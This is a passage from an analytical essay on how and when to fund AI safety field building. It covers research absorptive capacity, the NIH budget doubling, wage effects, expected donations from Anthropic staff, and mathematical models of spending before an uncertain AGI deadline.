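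Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software projects that Ord cites, that adding staff to a late project makes it later, partly because experienced workers have to stop and train the new staff. The business examples Ord knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and starting earlier increases the risk of working on the wrong problem.

People also have to learn to do research before they can supervise it, and they usually supervise a few others before they run an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, another of the people Bergal asked, received a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He prepared for safety work through two bachelor's courses, a master's and part of a PhD, and in 2023 he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Ryan Kidd moved faster. He came to expect advanced AI soon in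 about 2020 and was co-leading MATS by late 2022, but he already had research training from a physics PhD. Recruiting people who trained in other fields can save years.

Fast growth makes supervisors scarcer. If supervision requires five years' experience and nobody leaves, a field that grows by 25% a year has about two juniors for each supervisor, and a field that doubles every year has 31.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

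The US government in effect ran a large test of absorptive capacity between 1998 and 2003, when it raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After inflation, the budget grew 76%, compared with 40% in the decade before. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004 after inflation. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how this affected biomedical researchers. The table covers the R01, the grant that lets a scientist run an independent laboratory, and equivalent awards.

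| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21% | 21% | 15% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35% | 35% | 24% |

By 2006 the NIH was awarding fewer of these grants than before the doubling, although its budget was about twice as large in cash terms. The extra money had attracted more applicants, and they kept applying after the growth ended. In 1998, 61% of successful first-time applicants won with their original proposal, but in 2007 only 28% did. The rest had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by about a year.

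Much of the harm fell on young researchers. Senior scientists used the new money to hire postdocs, who work in other people's laboratories after their PhDs, many of them from abroad, but the number of scientists running laboratories hardly changed. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect positions in academic research. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. These trends began long before the doubling, but the NIH did not use the extra money to reverse them.

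The effect on the research itself is harder to tell. American biomedical scientists published more papers each year after 1999, but the number rose at a steady rate, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning raised output only a little, though more for younger scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the doubling may have produced more or better science than these figures show, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

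Part of the trouble would have occurred even if the budget had kept pace with inflation, because a field needs fewer newcomers once it stops growing. If 5% of the scientists in a field of 1,000 leave each year, 50 newcomers a year keep its size constant. To reach 2,000 scientists in five equal yearly steps, the field has to take in 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000, so about two thirds of the places for newcomers disappear. If the same expansion takes twenty years, the intake peaks at about 148 before it drops to 100.

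Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the number built in a year, building one a year for five years causes one fifth as much total disruption as building all five in one year. They recommend steady increases, with bridge funding to support laboratories through sudden changes.

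This is good advice for a field that wants to remain at a higher level indefinitely. A funder who thinks the next three years will decide whether AI is safe might accept a lot of later disruption to get more people working sooner. This funder would also have little use for another of their recommendations, to favour younger scientists over equally good older ones because the younger ones have longer to use what they learn.

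### How much new money goes into wages

When funding grows faster than the supply of qualified people, employers bid against one another and pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in American wage data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay, so a significant part of any increase in government funding goes to raising scientists' pay. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what such funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

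Pay rose most for scientists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. The article *rerouting the pork barrel* adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these increases. That makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising for reasons unrelated to defence. The higher wages also raised costs for companies that received no government money, which discouraged some private research.

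Wages may absorb much of a sudden increase in research funding, but this effect should weaken as better pay attracts more people to train. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied significant changes in research budgets at five major US agencies since the Second World War. They estimated a return of 140 to 210% on government research outside defence, and found that the gains in business productivity appeared in the long run. Research may therefore be a good investment over several decades even if wages rise at first, but for AI safety, the first few years may matter most.

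Safety organisations also compete for staff with AI companies that pay extremely well. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and the company had 5,300 employees three months later. Charities cannot match that pay, and if several of them receive large donations at once and bid for the same few people, they will mostly raise one another's costs.

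### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares. Other staff have also pledged shares. The company has promised to match their donations, giving three shares for each one donated by people who joined before mid-May 2024 and one for each donated by people who joined later. It has also put almost 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

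| Source | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not binding, and without a date |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Staff may not keep them |
| Company matching | $53 billion | Depends on staff donating |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Purposes much wider than AI safety |

The last three figures are TechCrunch's estimates, as reported by UA.News. The rows do not add up to a reliable total because the founders' figure uses the listing price, the fund's uses a later, higher price, and the founders may also be among the staff who made pledges. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes the founders' pledges as non-binding.

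Most of this money is not yet available. Eligible staff could transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading and can transfer another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, IBTimes UK reports. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further releases after each set of quarterly results in 2027, including up to 3 billion shares after the first-quarter results. Donations will therefore probably come in waves. Anthropic has already recorded a $2 billion expense for matching shares that staff donated in August, according to Protos, which implies that the staff themselves gave between about $700 million and $2 billion.

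AI safety will receive only part of the total. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million for studying how AI affects workers. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund may also pay communities that lose out from automation, but may not pay for lobbying. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, but TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the staff money will go to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism.

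Even a modest share of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matching would be large for the AI safety field. A tenth of it, spread over five years, would be about $1.5 billion a year, on top of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. Other AI companies could add to this. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI firms' valuations could lead to at least $37 billion a year in intended donations to all causes.

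The total could also fall quickly, because so much of it depends on one company's share price. A collapse in that price might well coincide with slower progress in AI, which would leave the field with less money but more time. Donors may also hold on to their wealth. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency because of the technology's dangers and promise.

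### Whether people or money is scarcer

In December 2026 the field as a whole seems shorter of experienced people than of money, although particular organisations still need funds. The shortage of grantmakers is a clear example. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which has about a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, gave away roughly $14 million per person in 2025. At that rate, giving away an extra $1.5 billion a year would take about 110 more grantmakers. Larger grants would reduce that number, because a $50 million grant does not take fifty times as long to assess as a $1 million one, but fewer, larger grants leave less room for new organisations.

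There is also demand for generalists who can manage teams, run operations, recruit staff or explain the work to outsiders. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that field builders are now shifting much of their effort towards finding them. When Bergal published the piece, Constellation was looking for a chief executive and Kairos was about to hire several generalists. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told her that many projects lack a founder or could achieve much more with a couple of excellent hires.

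Experienced researchers could relieve the shortage of mentors by doing less research and more mentoring. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that people doing direct work should spend more of their time on capacity building. Bergal thinks many of the people large safety organisations are now hiring would have more impact if they founded or helped start capacity-building projects. Both proposals would take time from current research, and that loss matters most to someone who thinks little time is left.

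Most of the people who report these shortages are employers or funders, and applicants have a different experience. Some organisations receive hundreds of applications for a single post and still leave it empty for months. Experienced professionals from other industries describe slow selection processes and interviewers who do not know how to judge their experience. Part of the problem may be a lack of people who can assess and manage newcomers, or reluctance to take a chance on them. Higher salaries would not solve that, because plenty of people already want the jobs.

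### Training people before the money arrives

A commenter on Bergal's post argued that the expected donations from Anthropic's staff make capacity building especially valuable now. When money is plentiful, the limit becomes the number of good people and projects to fund, and those take time to produce. Some programmes, such as MATS, also build on their own earlier success, which is another reason to start soon.

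The best time for people to finish training is about when the money to employ them arrives, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a field has 2,000 qualified people but can pay only 1,500 of them, so training one more adds nothing at first. Donations then double the number of paid posts to 3,000. This leaves 1,000 posts empty, and each extra person who can fill one adds a year of work every year, while another dollar for salaries adds almost nothing. People who finish training a year before the donations arrive may spend that year without a job or leave for another field. If they only begin training when the donations arrive, the posts stay empty until they finish.

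Many of Anthropic's staff won't be able to sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. That leaves time to run fellowships that last a few months, but not to train managers with five years' experience in AI safety, so organisations that need experienced managers will have to hire from other fields.

Preparation can also mean removing other obstacles to growth. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, spent months working out what would stop it growing quickly, KSL reports. It then raised money for a supply chain that can provide many more phones. A safety organisation might prepare by finding office space or promoting a second layer of managers before it has enough staff to need them.

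All this assumes that the donations arrive and that enough of them go to AI safety. Otherwise, the field will have trained people for jobs that don't exist, as biomedical science did before 2003. Field builders can limit the damage by teaching skills that are useful elsewhere, and funders can hold some money in reserve to support existing teams if donations fall. But a reserve is worth much less to a donor who expects the decisive period to end within three years.

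## Models of when to spend before an uncertain deadline

How much money a funder should keep in reserve, and how long a training programme it should fund, depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Nobody knows the date, and planning for the single most likely year is risky, because money saved for 2040 may be useless if the decisive period is over by 2030. Since 2015 several people have built mathematical models of this problem. Their recommended spending rates range from zero to about a third of a funder's money each year, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

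### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked whether people should aim AI safety work at a world in which AI comes soon or one in which it comes later. He counted the next twenty years as "soon" and the fifty years after that as "later". If AI comes later, there is time to recruit and train the people who will do most of the research. If it comes soon, someone has to look for solutions now, perhaps by guessing what kind of AI it will be. His comparison is therefore close to the choice between field building and direct work.

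The value of one more unit of work is the probability that AI arrives in the period it is aimed at, multiplied by how much the unit raises the chance of success. To estimate the second factor, he started from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of the problem. If it might take 100 researcher-years or 100,000, then going from 100 to 200 adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 10,000 to 20,000. In other words, the chance rises roughly in line with the logarithm of total work:

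chance of success = a + k × ln(total work)

One more unit of work then adds k divided by the total work. If a problem will eventually receive ten times as much work as another, an extra unit spent on it adds a tenth as much as one spent on the other.

With a relevance ratio to allow for nearsightedness, this gives Cotton-Barratt's first model:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × (total later work ÷ total soon work)

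He collected guesses for these ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of AI, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work done before AI arrives, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

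Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. His colleagues thought AI was more than four times as likely to come later as soon, but by these estimates a unit of work on the "soon" case was still worth about three times as much as a unit on the "later" case.

That model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much work others do afterwards. The second model makes the opposite assumption, that the total amount of work grows exponentially and anything added now grows along with it. Suppose people have done h units so far and the total will have multiplied by G when AI arrives. One extra unit today becomes G extra units out of a total of hG, which is an increase of 1/h whatever the value of G. The comparison therefore depends not on the arrival date but only on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received. The ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work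 on the "later" case is worth about one and a half times as much in this model.

The two models give opposite answers because they treat future researchers differently. In the first, an extra unit of "later" work adds to a total that other people will also contribute to, and that total is ten times larger than the "soon" one. In the second, the extra unit brings in its own share of those people, so only the threefold difference in past work reduces its relative value. The second model also drops the relevance ratio, presumably because early work can attract successors even if its results turn out to be useless. These two changes account for the fivefold gap between 3.3 and 0.66. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether growth is endogenous or exogenous, as in the models of movement growth.

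Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value, with neither better by several orders of magnitude, and that people should perhaps do a little more work for the case in which AI comes soon. He suspected that they were neglecting this case because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly look foolish afterwards.

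These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest guesses and 153 with the highest. The choice of a logarithm also matters, as he pointed out. If success instead rose with the square root of total work, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the ratio would be almost exactly 1. The guesses date from 2015, when the "soon" period ended in 2035. If the two periods are now considered equally likely and the other medians are kept, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour the early case. But the other medians must have changed as well, because far more people now work on AI that might arrive soon.

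### Dickens's case for waiting

Cotton-Barratt compared targets for work done today, while *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models how much of a fund to spend today. In the model, a donor has a fixed sum, decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) arrives at an unknown date. If total research spending falls short of an unknown requirement, everyone dies. Otherwise, the donor's benefit equals the logarithm of the money left over.

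The best plan depends on the median date for AGI:

- If the median is 100 years away, the donor spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.
- If it is around 2050, as surveys then suggested, spending peaks at about 3% a year.
- If it is ten years away, the donor spends 5% a year for the first decade, and 1 to 2% a year after that if AGI has not arrived.

When AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, the donor should therefore invest everything and wait. Waiting does so little harm partly because Dickens assumed that a donor can instantly turn any amount of money into research. He called this assumption unrealistic, and the NIH's experience after 1998 supports his view.

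William Kiely, a commenter, objected to the value placed on leftover money. He argued that if AGI goes well, the future will be so good that having more money hardly matters, so the donor should maximise the chance of survival. An earlier version of the model did that, and its optimal spending rates were much higher, in some cases using the whole remaining budget in a single decade. Dickens changed it because he was testing whether shorter timelines justify faster spending at all, and the result is more convincing if it holds even when money has other uses. The change was reasonable for his purpose, but it makes his 5% maximum a poor guide for a donor whose main concern is catastrophe.

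Another commenter asked how much labour, which seemed scarcer than money, should go to bringing in more people. Dickens reran the model with invented figures: the field has 1% of the labour it needs, capacity building increases that by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan was to do only capacity building until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He then corrected the model to reflect that researchers remain available after a decade's work, and still found that the field should do no research for thirty years.

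This is because, at 20% annual growth, the field takes about 25 years to go from 1% of the necessary labour to all of it, and research done before then uses labour that could otherwise help the field grow. Planning around the median date is also risky, because if AGI arrived in 2030 instead, the field would have about 5% of the labour it needed and would have done no research. Dickens was not sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

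### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model and reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy. Field building can add to both, since training produces researchers and, as they note, community building might count as influence.

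The model has three equations, shown here with their best guesses filled in. In these equations, x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, both in millions of dollars, and a prime means the rate of change per year.

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Spending reduces money (M), which otherwise grows at a rate r that starts at 20% a year and settles towards 8.5%. Research (R) grows with spending, but doubling the year's spending adds only 23% to the year's progress. Existing research loses value at 3% a year as it becomes irrelevant or people forget it. The equation for influence (I) also includes the term I^0.3, which makes influence easier to gain for people who already have it, and a factor c, which is the amount of influence a dollar buys. This factor falls as other groups start competing for the attention of AI developers.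 Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02, which would make influence fifty times as expensive as in 2015.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1, a funder with enough research could do without influence. When ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits progress. Cook and Corlouer chose ρ = 0.3 because they saw the problem as mainly technical but thought nobody could solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

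The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

(The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website omits the division, without which Q would not be a probability.) S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness helps little when a field is almost certain to fail or to succeed, and helps most in between.

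The funder then chooses the spending path with the highest value of

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) describes the probability of AGI arriving at each date. For every possible date, the model multiplies that probability by the chance of success on that date, then adds up the results. The last term takes off 2% a year for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically for three median AGI arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. "Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10%, and "hard" means 4%, with flatter curves for the harder cases. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year until 2030.

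| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, by the post's estimate. Another passage of the post gives the lowest figure in the table as 6.5%, so the percentages are rough. In each case, about half of the spending goes to influence.

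A harder problem raises the best spending rate when AGI is close and lowers it when AGI is far off, because the curve is S-shaped. A funder facing a hard problem and an early deadline has to spend quickly to get near the steep part of the curve. With twenty more years, the same funder can invest, and spend more heavily once it can afford to reach that part. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with a tenth of the original money did better to save more, and one with ten times the original money spent at a much higher rate.

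Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best path raised the discounted chance of success by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and a median deadline of 2030, which would turn a 20% chance into about 28%. For a hard problem and a median deadline of 2050, the gain was under 2%.

### Why spreading the money out helps

These results depend heavily on the exponent of 0.3. Ignoring interest, a funder with $100 million who spends $10 million a year for ten years gets 10 × 10^0.3, or about 20 units of research. Spending the full $100 million in one year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units, a fifth as much.

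Spending everything in a single year produces less than steady spending, even if the money earns interest first. At 20% a year, $100 million grows to $619 million after ten years, but spending that in one year produces about 7 units, a third of what steady spending produces. The exponent represents absorptive capacity only crudely.

This argument supports spreading money out, which does not always mean starting early. Ten years of steady spending from 2040 would produce as much research as ten years from 2022. But if AGI might arrive by 2030, a funder who wants eight years of steady spending before then has to start in 2022.

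How quickly results lose their value also affects timing. At a decay rate of 3% a year, research has a half-life of 23 years. At 25%, influence has a half-life of less than three years, since contacts change jobs and the company a funder knows well may fall behind. If a funder spends steadily for ten years and prices do not change, 54% of the research that remains useful at the end comes from the last five years, compared with 78% of the influence. This favours funding research early and buying influence later. However, the rising price of influence is a reason to buy it sooner, because a meeting that costs little now may be unaffordable once governments and large companies compete for the same people.

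### How far to trust the numbers

Tristan Cook chose the model's roughly 40 inputs himself, and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. His 90% range for the research exponent is 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.1, the slow funder in the example gets eight times as much research as the fast one, and at 0.6 it gets two and a half times as much.

Cook and Corlouer's financial inputs went out of date within weeks of publication on 24 October 2022. They put the wealth available to effective altruists at $32.3 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune of $17 billion, and his company FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. They had assumed that $4 billion was available for AI risk, and they calculated that halving that sum reduces the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. Bankman-Fried's fortune also inflated their 20% growth rate, which they based on growth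 from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion. Without his money, the growth is only about 6% a year. They also tested a rate of 5% and found that the funder should spend more slowly than in their main results but still faster than funders were spending.

At the end of November, Cook added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges and let the funder's wealth fall as well as rise. The best constant spending rate was now 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These figures come from few samples, but they are probably a better guide than the table, which assumes a median date and a level of difficulty that nobody knows. They still support spending faster than the 3% rate at the time, though by a much smaller margin.

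Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of research by people outside the funder's control. They argue that the model can ignore this research if there is little of it, but that the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. The second case is more realistic than it was in 2022, because AI companies and governments now employ many safety researchers. The model also holds returns fixed, although early grants can create organisations that make good use of larger grants later. Including this effect would probably strengthen the case for spending some money early. The model also leaves out any effect of spending on the date of AGI, or of better AI on the productivity of research.

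Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the model of patient spending, thought the general approach was right but that mistakes in the details made the numbers unreliable. One mistake involves the "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder can quickly spend part of its remaining money. Cook and Corlouer gave this last-minute research a lower exponent, 0.05, to represent worse returns. But a lower exponent gives a smaller result only if the number being raised is above 1, so whether last-minute returns are worse depends on the unit of money. They are worse than ordinary returns if $100 million is entered as 100 million, but better if it is entered as 0.1 billion. Cook accepted the criticism and said he had not recomputed the results. The main table leaves out the fire alarm, so this error does not affect it.

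Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. When there are several, a donor who expects the others to spend later has more reason to spend now, and one who expects them to spend soon has more reason to wait. Individual donors therefore should not simply copy the spending rate that would suit the whole field.

### Building capacity inside the same framework

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to field building. It combines money, people, skills and trust into a single stock of capacity, which grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. Each year the funder can "crunch", or use up some of this capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value.

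The funder should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity each year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. Even on short timelines, then, at least 90% of capacity should be left to grow each year. The field's spending should peak some time after the most likely date for AGI, because its capacity grows faster than the chance of acting before AGI falls.

That is a strong case for field building, but it depends on the assumed growth rate. If a field's own efforts increase its capacity by 20 to 40% a year, there is good reason to delay direct work. AI safety's headcount has grown at about that pace, but outside events caused part of the growth, and that part would continue even if everyone switched to direct work. The model also assigns almost no probability to AGI in the first few years, because the curve it uses for timelines starts at zero. Cook and Corlouer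 acknowledge that a realistic chance of very early AGI would call for more crunching at the start.

### How precisely a funder needs to know the date

Although the best spending rate can vary from 5% to 35%, better forecasts seem to help mainly when a funder is nearly certain of a wrong one. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could raise the discounted chance of success by roughly 20 to 40% by switching to the other, though the post is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the forecasts made almost no difference to the best plan.

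In March 2026, Toby Ord, who wrote the 2014 essay on the timing of labour, argued against that kind of certainty in *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. He points out that even people known for short timelines have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050.

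Ord uses his own books as an example. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he once thought AI was too close for him to start another. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students, which he lists among projects that take years to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

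The calculation is only as good as the forecast it uses. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, a five-year project begun in 2026 keeps less than half its value. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) says that forecasts from several independent methods have moved earlier and that the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. It adds that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right, although it treats the uncertainty as irreducible.

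Ord also gives extra weight to direct work done now, because it is more neglected now than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglect makes an hour of direct work worth twice as much today, a project that keeps 80% of its value must otherwise be two and a half times as good to compete. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it.

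### Different answers for researchers and funders

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares how much good a person can do in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is. For someone trying to prevent AI systems from taking over, the benefit is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.

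Two contributors estimated that second factor separately. One put the future's value 29% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and the other put it 54% higher, mainly because they expect a sudden early transition to concentrate power in very few hands. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately may well be able to achieve that larger reduction, because so few others would have time to help.

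Money is more useful on somewhat longer timelines. With only a year or two left, it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, and experienced people would be the main constraint. With more time, funders can start organisations and train staff, and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can control. Forethought therefore expects efforts to prevent AI takeover to have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work towards the shorter end and funding towards the longer end. It also expects outreach to school and university students to be worth much less if AI research is automated by 2027. For other work on how well the future goes, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, it expects more leverage on timelines of over ten years.

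The estimates of the value of the future are weak. The two contributors' absolute estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, and they write that they might have favoured short timelines on a different day. The distinction between researchers and funders is more reliable, because it rests on how long money takes to turn into useful work. The comparison must also be weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by one in the 2035 scenario, but thinks the 2027 scenario is half as likely. The expected reductions in risk are then equal, and the greater value of the future in the 2035 scenario tips the choice towards it.

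### Which assumptions favour early spending

Dickens disagrees with Cook and Corlouer mainly about how quickly money can become research. If a donor can buy any amount of research at once, the best plan is to keep the money invested until AGI looks close. If each year's spending has steeply diminishing returns, later spending does not make up for most of the research missed in a year without spending, even when the investments do very well. The history of research funding supports the second assumption, although the exponent of 0.3 is a guess.

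An expected increase in other people's spending also favours giving early. Under the same exponent, if the field's yearly research budget triples, an extra dollar adds less than half as much. A donor who waited for the increase would need to earn 8.5% a year for more than nine years to make up the difference. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety communications, policy and field building, reasons similarly without a model, urging individual donors to start new projects before the money from AI companies arrives so that large funders have something to expand. The author is confident about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. According to *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, some grantmakers in other causes are already giving more in 2026 to smooth the expected jump.

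Better research tools favour waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when an AI company should pause development to learn more about safety. The useful knowledge gained from a pause equals the productivity of research at that time, multiplied by the length of the pause and by the fraction of the knowledge that still applies later. If AI doubles researchers' productivity within a year, and a fifth of what they could learn now would be obsolete by then, a pause next year yields two and a half times as much useful knowledge as a pause of the same length now. According to the paper, delay is worthwhile only if better AI speeds up the research and much of what people learned earlier would have gone out of date. Experienced staff and working organisations are therefore better candidates for early money than results about one particular AI model, which probably go out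 of date sooner.

Computing power for safety research also tends to grow even if no one deliberately delays spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI companies complete a rapid advance in 18 months, and a constant 5% share for safety provides twice as much computing power after six months as at the start. If returns diminish, this growth is a reason to raise the share early, unless stronger models make later computing much more useful.

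All the spending models here treat AGI as the deadline for safety work. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson dispute that in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research. They argue that donors who take advanced AI seriously could earn 10 to 100 times their money, and should spend most of it during the period of very rapid progress that might come when AI systems do AI research. With the exponent of 0.3, even a hundredfold return would not be enough, because turning $100 million into $10 billion and spending it in one year would produce about 16 units of research, compared with 20 from spending the original sum steadily over ten years. Their argument therefore holds only if money buys far more in that period than it does now, which might happen if donors could hire millions of AI researchers. Donors would also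 have to keep their wealth, and their ability to act, as the world changes.

Field building depends especially on the time remaining, because recruits need time both to do their own work and to bring in others. A donor who expects AGI around 2040 and believes that members cause most of the field's growth should put most early money into people. A donor who expects AGI by 2029 should also spend quickly, but mainly on researchers who can start now.

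## What early investment did to AI safety research

The spending models assume that early money produces researchers and results the field would otherwise lack. AI safety has had paid staff since 2000, so its history provides some check on that assumption.

### Who paid for what, and when

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of powerful AI. By 2005 its staff had realised that such AI might cause human extinction and began working on how to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford that year. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that people at MIRI and FHI wrote most of the influential early articles on AI risk, although only a minority of them had a background in technical AI research. A few private donors supported this work at first, and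 MIRI's main donor was the investor Peter Thiel.

Far more money arrived in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new all-volunteer non-profit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research. FLI invited proposals and received nearly 300. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes some of the 37 winning projects, which shared about $7 million. Their subjects included how machines could learn what people want, how AI systems could explain their decisions, and how to keep weapons under human control. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, won much less than the average. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that its $49,310 would pay for another year of work by a part-time researcher.

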